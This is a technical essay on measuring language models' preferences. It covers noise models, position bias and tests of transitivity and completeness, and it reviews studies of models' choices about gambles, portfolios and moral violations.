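Lowering the temperature also reduces the noise. Odds of 3 to 2 in favor of X at a temperature of 1 become 9 to 4 at 0.5, and at 0 the model should always pick X. Identical answers at a temperature of 0 therefore don't show that a preference is strong, and a model can have a ranking and still give varied answers at a temperature of 1.

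Researchers who read the logits have to add up the probabilities of all the tokens for the same label, since a vocabulary may contain several, such as "A" with and without a space before it. The model may also put probability on tokens that aren't labels. Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on such tokens, which gave it the lowest score on Buchanan and Foster's "completeness index", 0.758. That index doesn't measure gaps, and a model can score badly on it merely because it tends to begin with a formatting mark.

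### One score per item, plus noise

To summarize the choice probabilities, researchers usually assume that each item has one score and that independent noise disturbs the scores whenever the model chooses. In the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's version, the score of item X follows a bell curve with mean μ(X) and variance σ²(X), which gives

p(X, Y) = Φ( (μ(X) − μ(Y)) / √(σ²(X) + σ²(Y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The Bradley–Terry model uses a slightly different noise distribution and the same amount of noise for every item:

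p(X, Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(Y) − s(X))).

If X scores 2 and Y scores 1, for example, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that X will be chosen over Y 73 percent of the time. In both models, the item with the higher average score is chosen more than half the time, so the majority choices can't form a cycle. Tests for intransitivity rely on this property.

Language models fit this description exactly within a single question. Buchanan and Foster prove that the formula for token probabilities gives the same result as adding a particular kind of random noise to each logit and picking the token with the highest total. But the result concerns only the labels in one prompt, so it holds for any language model, whatever it prefers. We need an experiment to find out whether a kayak keeps the same score when the model compares it with a horse, then a parrot, then $500.

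A good fit doesn't rule out gaps either, especially in Thurstone's version, where some items can be noisier than others. In the choice between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album, suppose the egg has a mean score of 0, the egg with a dollar 1, and the album 0. If the standard deviation is 0.43 for either egg and 10 for the album, the model will pick the egg with a dollar over the plain egg 95 percent of the time, but over the album only 54 percent of the time. This looks like a gap that persists after sweetening. A researcher could distinguish noise from a gap by adding the dollar to the album instead. With so much independent noise, the album with a dollar would beat the plain album only about 53 percent of the time, whereas a chooser with a gap would reliably take the dollar.

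### Position and menu effects

A bias toward one position adds to the difference between the two options' logits. Suppose the log-odds of picking X over Y would be d without any bias, and that being listed first adds α to an option's log-odds. The log-odds of picking the first option are then α + d when X comes first and α − d when Y does. Half the difference between these two values is d, so researchers who can see the logits can remove the bias.

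Averaging the two choice probabilities, as Mazeika and colleagues do, is less exact. If d is 1 and α is 3, the model picks X 98 percent of the time when it comes first and 12 percent of the time when it comes second. The average is 55 percent, but it would be 73 percent without the order bias. The average still favors X, but it makes a moderate preference look like a near-tie.

On this account, position should matter most when the options are close in value. Buchanan and Foster found this when they gave seven open-weight models three kinds of choices, each in both orders, and counted how often a model picked the same position both times.

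| Choice | Position decided |
|---|---|
| One portfolio has a higher return and less risk | 0% |
| One has a higher return but more risk | 14% |
| The two have equal estimated value to the model | 42% |

When offered the same portfolio under both labels, several models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4 31B, almost always picked the same label. This does no harm when the portfolios are identical, but it shows that a model's answers can be very consistent even when it has nothing to choose between.

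Buchanan and Foster found that reasoning before answering strengthened position bias in all four small models they tested. For Llama 3.1 8B, α rose from 0.17 to 2.63, which raised its chance of picking the first of two equally good portfolios from 54 to 93 percent. Qwen3-8B went from favoring the first option to favoring the second. Reasoning also made the models respond more sharply to the portfolios themselves, but this effect was smaller than the increase in bias. The result may not hold for larger models trained to reason at length.

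Reasoning also changes what the token probabilities measure. Once a model has written an argument for X, it will probably pick X, so the probabilities at that point mostly reflect the argument it happened to write. Researchers have to sample many arguments to estimate p(X, Y).

Buchanan and Foster also added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others. If each item has a fixed score and Bradley–Terry noise, this shouldn't change the odds between the original two, but it did in every model. The average score corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 1.2 for Llama 3.1 8B and about 15 for Gemma 4 31B. The models' rankings were fairly stable, but the strength of their preferences depended on which other options were offered.

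### Larger models look more consistent

Mazeika and colleagues studied whether language models have coherent values or merely repeat opinions from their training data. They reported that larger models came closer, on several measures, to having a utility function.

The researchers used decisiveness as a stand-in for completeness. Decisiveness is how confidently a model picks the same item across different versions of a question, and larger models were more decisive. They measured transitivity by drawing random triples of items and calculating the probability of a cycle, which fell below 1 percent in the largest models. Thurstone's model also predicted choices more accurately for larger models, including choices the researchers had not used to fit it.

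The larger models also behaved more like expected-utility maximizers, in that the value they placed on a gamble was closer to the average value of its outcomes. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted score more than 60 percent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that decisiveness alone would prove little, because a model could give firm but arbitrary answers to every question. But such a model would produce many cycles, so decisiveness and the rarity of cycles together are good evidence that one ranking explains most of the larger models' choices among these items. Chawla and colleagues have since argued that several rankings predict models' choices better than one.

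We can learn much less about gaps from the results. A model with a gap between two items counts as fully decisive if it always names the same one, and it averages 50 percent over the two orders if it always picks whichever comes first.

Mazeika and colleagues interpret that second pattern as indifference. When they offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it picked option A in both orders. It picked the money in both orders when they raised the amount to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000. They concluded that GPT-4o picks option A when it is indifferent. They supported this by showing that Thurstone's model predicts the choices of many language models better when it treats such answers as ties.

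Better predictions show that these answers indicate little about which item the model values more, but not that it values them equally. If GPT-4o were indifferent at $3,000, an extra $100 should have been enough to make it take the money. If it had kept answering "A" from $2,000 to $6,000, it would have had either a gap in its preferences or a preference too weak to overcome its bias toward "A". The three reported amounts are too far apart to distinguish indifference from these other two possibilities.

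This affects how we should read their most striking results, the exchange rates calculated from the fitted scores. They found, for example, that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The calculation assumes that the model is indifferent at one exact rate. If the model has a preferential gap there, it has at best a range of rates at which it prefers neither option.

### What a count of cycles shows

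Since noise alone can produce cycles, we need to know how many to expect before we can interpret a count.

If a model chooses at random within each pair, three items have eight equally likely sets of answers. Two of these are cycles, so the expected rate of cycles is 25 percent. Suppose instead that the model ranks X over Y over Z and follows this ranking independently on each pair with probability q. It produces a cycle if it departs from the ranking only on X and Z, which has probability q²(1 − q), or if it follows the ranking only on X and Z, which has probability q(1 − q)². These add up to q(1 − q), so a model that follows its ranking 90 percent of the time is expected to produce cycles in 9 percent of triples.

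Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, had three language models judge which of two long answers to a question was better, and counted the cycles. They treat a triple as untestable when the first two comparisons don't form a chain, for example when Y beats both X and Z. If they left all of these triples out of the count, a judge that chose by coin flip would produce cycles in half of the remaining triples, and a judge that followed a ranking 90 percent of the time would produce them in about 23 percent. The last two columns show how often a judge would have to follow a fixed ranking to produce the reported cycle rate under each way of counting.

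| Judge | Cycles reported | Needed if all triples count | Needed if only chains count |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 95% | 98% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.2% | 86% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.3% | 81% | 94% |

All three rates are thus compatible with a judge that has a transitive ranking and sometimes departs from it. Random sampling probably caused few of the departures, because Jahan and colleagues asked each question three times at a temperature of 0 and took the majority answer. Position bias could have caused many of them, depending on the order in which the answers were shown. Jahan and colleagues illustrate their test with the pairs X–Y, Y–Z and Z–X. A judge that always picked the first answer would prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, which is a cycle. If the last pair were shown as X–Z, the same judge would prefer X to Z, and there would be no cycle.

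The choice of items also affects how many cycles appear. Suppose a model follows the Bradley–Terry formula. Three items spaced one point apart will produce a cycle about 13 percent of the time, while three items spaced four points apart will produce one less than 0.1 percent of the time, even though the kind of noise is the same. This makes it hard to compare the cycle rates in *Utility Engineering*, where many of the items differ enormously, with those of judges comparing two reasonable answers to the same question.

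The direction of the cycles is more informative than their number. In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X always multiply to 1, so this kind of noise produces cycles equally often in both directions. If a model's cycles repeatedly run in the same direction, such noise can't fully explain them.

### What a forced choice erases

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, show how a forced choice between two options hides whether a person is torn because both matter to them or doesn't care about either. They describe a person who judges by several priorities, such as saving the most people and protecting family. Each priority has its own complete ranking, like a subagent.

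When the person compares X with Y, the weighted evidence from the priorities that favor X adds up to s⁺, and the evidence from those that favor Y adds up to s⁻. The person is indifferent if the total, s⁺ + s⁻, is below a threshold. Otherwise, the person is conflicted if s⁺ and s⁻ differ by less than a fraction t of the total, and has a preference if they differ by at least that much.

Suppose the threshold is 0.03, t is 0.2, and someone must decide what a runaway trolley should spare. In each case below, she then gets a slightly better reason to spare X.

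| X and Y | s⁺ | s⁻ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plastic bag and an old sandwich | 0.01 | 0.01 | indifferent |
| The same, with a better reason to spare X | 0.03 | 0.01 | prefers X |
| Her mother and 1,000 strangers | 0.45 | 0.45 | conflicted |
| The same, with a better reason to spare X | 0.47 | 0.45 | conflicted |

The improvement settles the choice about the sandwich but not the one about her mother, as in the sweetening test. Flanigan and Si prove that the Bradley–Terry model, and Thurstone's with equal noise, are the special case in which the threshold and t are both zero and every case is judged separately on each priority. Then only the difference between s⁺ and s⁻ affects the choice. That difference rises from 0 to 0.02 in both dilemmas, so these models predict the same answers for both.

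At the other extreme, if t is 1, the person has a preference only when no priority opposes it, which is the rule of a veto committee. Single-score models are at the opposite end of the same scale, so anyone who analyzes forced choices with a single-score model has assumed that value of t from the start.

Forced choices can still show signs of conflict if the chooser settles it by something other than the small difference in the evidence. If the woman flips a coin whenever she is conflicted, a better reason to spare her mother won't change how often she spares her. If she always picks the first option when conflicted, swapping the order will reverse her choice. But if she goes by the small difference in the evidence, as the single-score models assume, her forced choices contain no sign that she was torn.

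Conflict of this kind seems to be common in people. Flanigan and Si examined 20 interviews in which participants decided which of two patients should get a kidney. In 18, the participant showed some sign of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying that the choice was hard. In simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their priorities. Researchers can give language models a similar option, although a model may decline to choose for reasons other than a gap in its preferences.

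Questions about one case at a time can also miss preferences about the whole pattern of choices. Suppose someone has two gifts for two children and wants each child to get one. If we ask only who should get the first gift, her answer depends on who will get the second. She may seem indifferent about each gift even though she strongly prefers an even split, and no number of such questions will reveal that preference. Flanigan and Si note that preferences of this kind can produce cyclic answers even when the person's ranking of the overall patterns has no cycle.

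## Testing a model's choices for intransitivity

Noise, position bias and a real cycle in preferences can all produce the same number of cyclic answers, so counting cycles can't distinguish them. Psychologists faced this problem before language models existed, because people also give different answers when asked the same question again. They developed tests that each take the choice probabilities for three options and check whether a particular kind of chooser with transitive preferences could produce them.

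### Three tests

*Weak stochastic transitivity* requires only that the majority choices follow a ranking:

if p(A, B) ≥ ½ and p(B, C) ≥ ½, then p(A, C) ≥ ½.

*Strong stochastic transitivity* requires more under the same conditions:

p(A, C) ≥ the larger of p(A, B) and p(B, C).

*Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) gives the reason for the stronger condition. Suppose all the options lie on one scale, with B between A and C, and only the distance between two options determines how reliably someone picks the higher one. A and C are at least as far apart as either of the other pairs, so the choice between them should be at least as reliable. Chawla and colleagues use this condition to test for a single ranking with noise. It holds in the Bradley–Terry model, and in Thurstone's model when every item is equally noisy.

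The *triangle inequality* tests for a mixture of rankings, in which the chooser draws one of several complete rankings at random each time and follows it:

p(A, B) + p(B, C) + p(C, A) ≤ 2.

A single ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", because all three together form a cycle. The sum is the average number of these statements that a ranking agrees with, so it can't be more than 2.

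The same argument applied to the opposite circle shows that the sum can't be less than 1. The name comes from another way to write the condition, p(C, A) ≤ p(C, B) + p(B, A), which resembles the rule that no side of a triangle is longer than the other two combined.

With up to five options, some mixture of rankings fits the choices if and only if every triple of options satisfies the triangle inequality. With six or more, every triple can satisfy it even though no mixture fits, so researchers have to search for a mixture directly.

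### Five triples

The table applies the tests to five sets of choice probabilities.

| | p(A, B) | p(B, C) | p(C, A) | Sum | Weak | Strong | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy ranking | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.50 | passes | passes | passes |
| Strong cycle | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.70 | fails | fails | fails |
| Three rankings | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 | fails | fails | passes |
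| Uneven errors | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 2.35 | passes | fails | fails |
| Gap | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.95 | fails | fails | passes |

No mixture of rankings can produce the strong cycle. If the chooser sometimes follows a ranking and sometimes chooses cyclically, the excess over 2 is the minimum share of the time it must choose cyclically. A sum of 2.7 therefore requires cyclic choices at least 70 percent of the time.

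In the third row, the majority choices form a cycle although the chooser never has cyclic preferences. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) illustrates this with a professor who meets a student three times a week. She always picks the meeting place closest to where she has just taught. On Mondays she ranks the alumni center (A) over the library (B) over the coffee shop (C), on Wednesdays B over C over A, and on Fridays C over A over B. She therefore picks A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. The student, who doesn't know her timetable, wonders whether she is irrational.

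The fourth row passes the weak test, since the chooser picks A over C 55 percent of the time. But under a mixture of rankings, C can rank above A only when B ranks above A or C ranks above B. Each of those happens 5 percent of the time, so the chooser should pick C over A at most 10 percent of the time, but it does so 45 percent of the time. The chooser may always rank A over B over C but find A and C unusually hard to compare, and so make many more mistakes on that pair.

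In the last row, A is a Fabergé egg plus a dollar, B is the egg alone and C is a wedding album. The chooser tosses a coin whenever the album is an option, and picks A over B 95 percent of the time. These choices fail the weak test, which treats a probability of exactly one half as a tie. Since A ties with C and C ties with B, A should also tie with B. The choices pass the triangle inequality, and someone who drew at random between a ranking with the album at the top and one with it at the bottom would choose in much the same way.

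### Gambles designed to produce cycles

The psychologist Amos Tversky published the best-known experiment on intransitive choice in 1969. He used five gambles, from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Each step raises the chance of winning by 1 in 24 and lowers the prize by 25 cents. Someone who ignores small differences in probability will take the larger prize when two gambles are next to each other in the series, but may take the better chance when they are far apart. These choices form the same kind of cycle as the coffee drinker's choices between cups.

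Tversky selected eight students who seemed prone to such cycles and reported that some of them had intransitive preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalyzed his data with the triangle inequality and found that only one of the eight violated it by more than chance would explain. They then gave three sets of gambles to 18 new participants, and only one person clearly violated the inequality, on two of the sets. So most people's choices on these gambles fit a mixture of rankings.

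Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) reported poor transitivity and a strong position bias in several language models. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) seems to be the first paper to apply the weak test and the triangle inequality to language models. The researchers gave Tversky's gambles and four similar sets to ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. Five were base models, trained only to continue text, and five were further trained to chat or follow instructions. The researchers asked about every pair in both orders, in six formats and with ten random seeds, collecting 60,000 answers.

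The researchers combined the two orders, which gave 20 answers for each pair in each format. With so few answers, a model can fail a test by chance, so they calculated *Bayes factors*. A Bayes factor here is the probability of the answers if the test's condition holds, divided by their probability if it need not hold. They counted a value above 3.16 as substantial evidence for transitivity and one below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it.

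Of the 600 Bayes factors, 11 fell below 0.316. Ten of these were for the triangle inequality and one was for the weak test. All 11 came from chat or instruction-following models, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct.

Passing the triangle inequality is weaker evidence of coherent preferences than it seems, because a model can pass without having any preferences about the gambles. If a model always picks whichever gamble comes first, its choice probability for every pair is 0.5 when averaged over the two orders. Every sum is then 1.5, which comfortably satisfies the inequality.

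### More models and exact probabilities

The same researchers found many more violations in a larger study, *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026). They tested 20 open-weight models and read the choice probabilities from the first token instead of counting answers. They averaged the probabilities across the two orders and passed a model on a set of gambles only if all ten triples in it passed. With five sets and six formats, each model had 30 chances to pass.

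Models passed the weak test between 9 and 30 times. Instruction-tuned models passed it 24.4 times on average, and base models 19.9 times. Base models did better on the triangle inequality, passing 28.5 times on average, compared with 24.9 for instruction-tuned models. One would expect this pattern if the base models' choices were closer to coin flips. Choice frequencies near one half easily satisfy the triangle inequality, but chance can put them on either side of one half, which can make a model fail the weak test.

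The temperature results point to the same weakness in the triangle test. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 increased the average number of passes from 25.2 to 28.1, while results on the weak test stayed about the same. A higher temperature pulls every probability toward one half without changing which option is more likely. Suppose a model has a cycle of three choices and makes each with probability 0.73, so the probabilities sum to 2.19. Doubling the temperature lowers each probability to 0.62 and the sum to 1.87. The model now passes the triangle test, but its majority choices still form the same cycle.

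When the models did produce cycles, they tended to go in the direction that Tversky's gambles encourage. Among 6,000 triples, Song and colleagues found 222 cycles in which the model chose the larger prize between neighboring gambles and the better chance between distant ones, and 108 cycles in the opposite direction. Random errors around one ranking should not favor one direction so heavily, so some models probably weigh small and large differences differently. However, five of the 20 models had more cycles in the opposite direction.

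When the researchers also showed 12 of the models their own ten most recent choices before each new question, the average number of passes on the weak test fell from 22.7 to 11.1. A chooser with stable preferences should be unaffected by seeing its past choices, or perhaps become more consistent. Results also depended heavily on the sequence of questions. Llama 2 13B passed the triangle inequality all 30 times with one sequence and never with another.

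Song and colleagues conclude that language models violate transitivity on these gambles far more often than people do. But the comparison is uneven, because researchers allow for sampling error when they test people, and exact token probabilities have no sampling error. Without that allowance, 4 of Regenwetter's 18 participants (22 percent) failed the triangle inequality on an updated version of Tversky's gambles, while the language models failed it about 11 percent of the time.

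### Moral trade-offs

Wasson and colleagues applied similar tests to moral judgments to find out whether language models weigh moral values against each other or merely produce answers that sound right. A model that weighs values should at least be able to rank them.

The researchers used seven moral principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. Each question described two violations and asked which was morally worse. The violations included a boy setting traps to kill stray cats (physical care) and the American ambassador joking in Britain about the stupidity of Americans (loyalty). They wrote a question for each of the 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both presentation orders, so each model got 12 sets of 21 questions.

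They checked each set in three ways:

1. Whether one ranking of the seven principles matched every majority choice, which is the weak test.
2. Whether one ranking matched every choice with a probability of at least 0.9.
3. Whether any mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings reproduced all 21 probabilities.

| Model | One ranking | One ranking, decisively | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 |
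| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All five | 36 of 60 | 8 | 13 |

Although 24 of the 60 sets failed the weak test, the 36 that passed are far more than chance would produce. A model that settled each of the 21 pairs by coin toss would produce a ranking only 0.24 percent of the time. Many of the sets that failed came close to passing, with only one or two cyclic triples out of 35.

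All 13 sets that fit a mixture also fit a single ranking. None of them showed the professor's pattern, in which varying but transitive rankings produced a cycle in her majority choices. Wasson and colleagues conclude that when a model's choices are transitive, one ranking usually explains them.

The mixture test can fail a model whose ranking is clear, so the low number of sets that fit a mixture should be interpreted with care. Suppose a model picks A over B and B over C 99 percent of the time, and A over C 92 percent of the time. The sum is 0.99 + 0.99 + 0.08 = 2.06, which is above 2, so no mixture of rankings fits. Yet the model follows the ranking A over B over C at least 92 percent of the time on every pair. Something like this must have happened in the one set where Llama 4 was decisive, since that set failed the test. The count of 13 also does not distinguish a tiny excess over 2 from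 a strong cycle.

### Reversing the order

Reversing the order in which a model read the violations changed the ranking or the list of cyclic triples in 26 of 30 cases, and in 8 of these it also changed whether the set passed the weak test. If a model ranks moral principles, the order shouldn't matter. GPT-5.2 was the most stable and gave the same result in both orders at three of the six levels of severity.

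Some of these changes were small. At the highest severity level, GPT-5.2 only swapped authority and sanctity, which were next to each other in its ranking. Grok's ranking at the same level almost completely reversed. In the original order, it judged a man who stops his wife from leaving home to be the worst of the seven, and the ambassador's joke to be the least bad. In the reversed order, the two switched places. The second ranking was also decisive, with a probability of at least 0.9 for every pair. Even the strictest test for a single ranking can therefore pass a set of choices that hardly anyone would call a moral judgment.

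Position bias can also produce cycles in the choices of a model whose underlying ranking is transitive. Suppose a model scores violations A, B and C at 0, 2 and 4 for wrongness, and its log-odds of picking one over another equal the difference between their scores. Being listed first adds 3 to a violation's log-odds of being picked. The original order lists A before B and B before C, and the reversed order lists B before A and C before B.

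| | Picks B over A | Picks C over B | Picks C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 27% | 27% | 73% |
| Reversed order | 99% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Average | 63% | 63% | 87% |

In the original order, the model chooses by position in the two close comparisons and by wrongness in the distant one. It therefore picks A over B, B over C and C over A, which fails all three tests. In the reversed order, position and wrongness favor the same option in each comparison, so the same model appears to have a decisive ranking.

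If the researchers list the violations in a fixed sequence, a constant bias of this kind can produce a cycle in one order but not in both. A cycle that appears in both orders is therefore better evidence of intransitivity. Wasson and colleagues' data contain a possible example. At the second level of severity, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek each had only one cyclic triple, and it was the same for both models in both orders. It consisted of a staff member interrupting the mayor's speech, a boy telling a woman that she looks like her bulldog, and a former general saying that he would never buy an American product. The researchers didn't rephrase the question, so its wording could still have influenced both models.

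### Structure created by pooling

Researchers often average a model's answers over many questions before analyzing them. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over its 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the weak test and the mixture test. Those four also had nearly the same ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last, as in an earlier study of people. Someone who saw only the averages might conclude that these models share a stable moral outlook with each other and with people.

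Gemini's results show most clearly why this conclusion is unsafe. Its average over 12 sets fits a mixture of rankings, but none of the individual sets does. This can happen because violations in opposite directions cancel when averaged. If a model's choice on each pair follows a cycle 90 percent of the time in one set and the opposite cycle 90 percent of the time in another, every average is 0.5, which easily fits a mixture of rankings. But if every set fits a mixture of rankings, the average must too, because combining those mixtures in equal shares gives a mixture that fits the average.

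For the weak test, averaging can also create cycles where there were none, as in this example from Wasson and colleagues.

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Majority ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | A, B, C |
| Second set | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.00 | B, C, A |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.45 | none |

Something similar may have happened to Llama 4, the only model that failed after pooling. Its averages contained 11 cyclic triples, although none of its individual sets had more than five.

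Wasson and colleagues write that the pooled rankings matched none of the individual ones. This is correct for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but their detailed results show that GPT-5.2 gave its pooled ranking in both orders at the fourth level of severity.

An average across many situations could still be useful for estimating how often a model will judge a violation of physical care to be worse than one of loyalty, but it doesn't show that the model applies a ranking in any particular situation. The choice of examples may also partly explain the shared ranking. People had rated the violations of physical care as more serious than those of loyalty at every level, so a model that judged only seriousness would tend to put physical care above loyalty.

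Averaging over presentation order is easier to defend than averaging over situations. In the example with scores of 0, 2 and 4, averaging the two orders recovers the correct ranking. Wasson and colleagues tested the moral judgments in each order separately, then with everything pooled. Removing position bias from the log-odds before running any test would have helped to separate it from intransitivity.

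### First tokens, reasoning and other subjects

Wasson and colleagues read each judgment from the first token of the answer, which may not be a label. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) points out that the token may also only look like a label, such as the "A" that opens an ordinary sentence. Neither problem seems serious here, because the labels were the numbers 1 and 2, and on average they received between 98.4 and 99.99 percent of the probability.

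A more serious limitation is that none of the five models could reason before answering. Models sometimes reach different conclusions when they can reason first, and Wasson and colleagues leave open whether this would make the judgments more transitive. Reasoning might not remove the effect of order, since it strengthened position bias in the four small models that Buchanan and Foster tested on investment portfolios.

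How transitive a model's choices are also depends on what it is choosing between. For those portfolios, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports transitivity scores from 0.957 for Qwen3-8B to 1.000 for Llama 3.1 70B and the OpenAI models, where 1 means no cycles. The portfolios differ only in return and risk, so a model can compare all of them in the same way. But a model may weigh different considerations when it compares a cruel remark with an interrupted speech than when it compares the speech with a disloyal remark. We therefore can't infer from the moral results how often the same models would be intransitive about money or anything else.

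### What a failed test shows

If a model fails the weak test, no single ranking can match its majority choices, but it might be switching between several rankings, like the professor. If it also fails the triangle inequality, no mixture of complete rankings explains its choices. Its preferences still might not be intransitive, because mistakes could be more common on some pairs than others, or the model could have a position bias.

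The preferences could also be incomplete. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that with forced choices, the triangle inequality tests for transitivity and completeness together. A failed test is evidence only against complete rankings without ties. With five options, there are more than a thousand times as many transitive sets of preferences as there are rankings of this kind.

If a model tosses a coin to settle its gap between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, its choices satisfy the triangle inequality. But if it follows a habit that completes a cycle, all three probabilities are 1 and their sum is 3, the largest possible violation, even though the model's only actual preference is for the extra dollar.

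Passing the tests doesn't rule out intransitivity either. Birnbaum, a psychologist who commented on Regenwetter's work in 2011, gave examples of problems with both the weak test and the triangle inequality. A simple case is a chooser who follows a cycle in one direction half the time and in the opposite direction otherwise. Every choice probability is 0.5, so the choices pass both tests, although the chooser is never transitive.

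The best evidence for a real cycle would be a sum well above 2 that persists in both presentation orders and under several wordings. The model should also be allowed not to choose, because otherwise the result could come from a habit it uses to settle gaps in its preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues recommend letting people say that they are indifferent. A language model would also need a way to say that it can't compare the options.

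## Testing for several rankings inside one model

A model that uses different transitive rankings on different occasions can make majority choices that form a cycle, even if its preferences are never cyclic. Wasson and colleagues found little evidence of mixed rankings in models' moral judgments. But Chawla and colleagues, who studied other models, concluded that several rankings often explain a language model's choices better than one.

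### From voters to one chooser

The idea comes from the study of voting. If equal numbers of voters hold the rankings A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, two-thirds majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, just as the three subagents did with pizzas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* credits this paradox to Nicolas de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. Chawla and colleagues trace it to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) applied the same reasoning to individuals, arguing that someone who judges options by many criteria can have circular preferences.

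If a chooser settles every question by a majority vote among these three rankings, it always picks A over B, B over C and C over A, which is a real cycle. If it instead draws one ranking at random each time, it picks A over B only two thirds of the time, and every choice follows a transitive ranking. Psychologists use the random draw to describe people whose tastes vary. For example, *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applied it to people with damage to part of the frontal lobe, who chose 15 times between each pair of five items.

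Chawla and colleagues expect to find several rankings inside a language model because millions of authors with incompatible values wrote its training text, and many people then rated its answers. They call this picture a "parliament of thoughts". In their mathematical model, a single ranking drawn at random determines each answer, rather than a vote among the rankings as the name suggests.

### Testing for a single ranking

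Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, on four tasks of 50 items each. Two tasks were factual and asked which of two US cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. The other two asked which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The people in the car task came from the Moral Machine, an experiment that asked the public how a self-driving car should act when it can't avoid a collision.

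Each task has 1,225 pairs. The researchers labeled the options with random letters and asked about every pair repeatedly, in four wordings and both orders. Models trained to reason did so before answering.

They then checked whether one ranking with random errors could explain the choices. Their test relies on strong stochastic transitivity, and works as follows:

1. Order the items by how often each one wins, averaged over all its comparisons.
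2. For every three items i, j and k in that order, measure how far p(i, k) falls short of the larger of p(i, j) and p(j, k). For example, if these are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7, the shortfall is 0.2. If p(i, k) is large enough, the shortfall is zero.
3. Find the curve that best predicts each choice from the difference between the two items' average win rates, on the condition that a larger difference never makes the stronger item less likely to win.
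4. Simulate 1,000 sets of answers from this curve, and count how many have an average shortfall as large as the real one.

For nearly every model and task, almost none did. The result held when the researchers analyzed each wording and order separately, but the effect was sometimes tiny. The typical excess over the simulations ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 0.09 for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine.

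The separate analyses show that differences between wordings don't fully explain the violations. They rule out position bias less convincingly, since it can create violations when every pair appears in only one order. Averaging the two orders within each wording would have dealt with both problems, because a constant position bias can't create violations once the orders are averaged.

The test also assumes that every item is equally noisy. A chooser whose score for the wedding album is much noisier than its score for the Fabergé egg, as in the earlier example, can fail badly even though it has only one score per item. Failing the test therefore doesn't show that a model has several rankings.

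### Fitting a mixture

To look for several rankings directly, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. Each component has its own score for every item, and the probability of picking item i over item j is

p(i, j) = Σₖ πₖ × [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + exp(θⱼₖ − θᵢₖ)) ],

where πₖ is the probability that component k decides, θᵢₖ is its score for item i, and αₖ is the probability that it ignores the scores and flips a coin. The researchers added the coin flip because language models often decline to choose in hard moral cases, or say that they are picking at random.

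Two components are enough to produce a cycle. For example, suppose a decisive component scores A, B and C at 8, 4 and 0, and a hesitant one scores them at 0, 0.5 and 1. Neither component chooses between any two of the options with equal probability.

| | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive component, used 25% of the time | 98% | 98% | 0.03% |
| Hesitant component, used 75% of the time | 38% | 38% | 73% |
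| Both together | 53% | 53% | 55% |

The decisive component is rare, but it determines the majority in the close comparisons, where the hesitant component is nearly neutral. The hesitant component determines the majority between A and C, where its preference is stronger. Without noise, two rankings could not produce a cyclic majority, because the more common one would determine the majority in every comparison.

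The researchers allowed up to five components and summarized each fit by an *effective component count*, exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ). The count is 1 if one component accounts for every choice, 2 if two components account for half the choices each, and about 1.4 if one accounts for 90 percent and another for 10 percent.

Finding the component rankings is harder than predicting choices from them. A chooser that uses the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A equally often picks each option half the time in every pair. So does one that uses B, A, C and C, A, B equally often, and so does one that chooses at random. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) explain in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that this is hard because the data don't show which choices came from the same component. Several choices known to come from one component, or a ranking of a whole list, would help.

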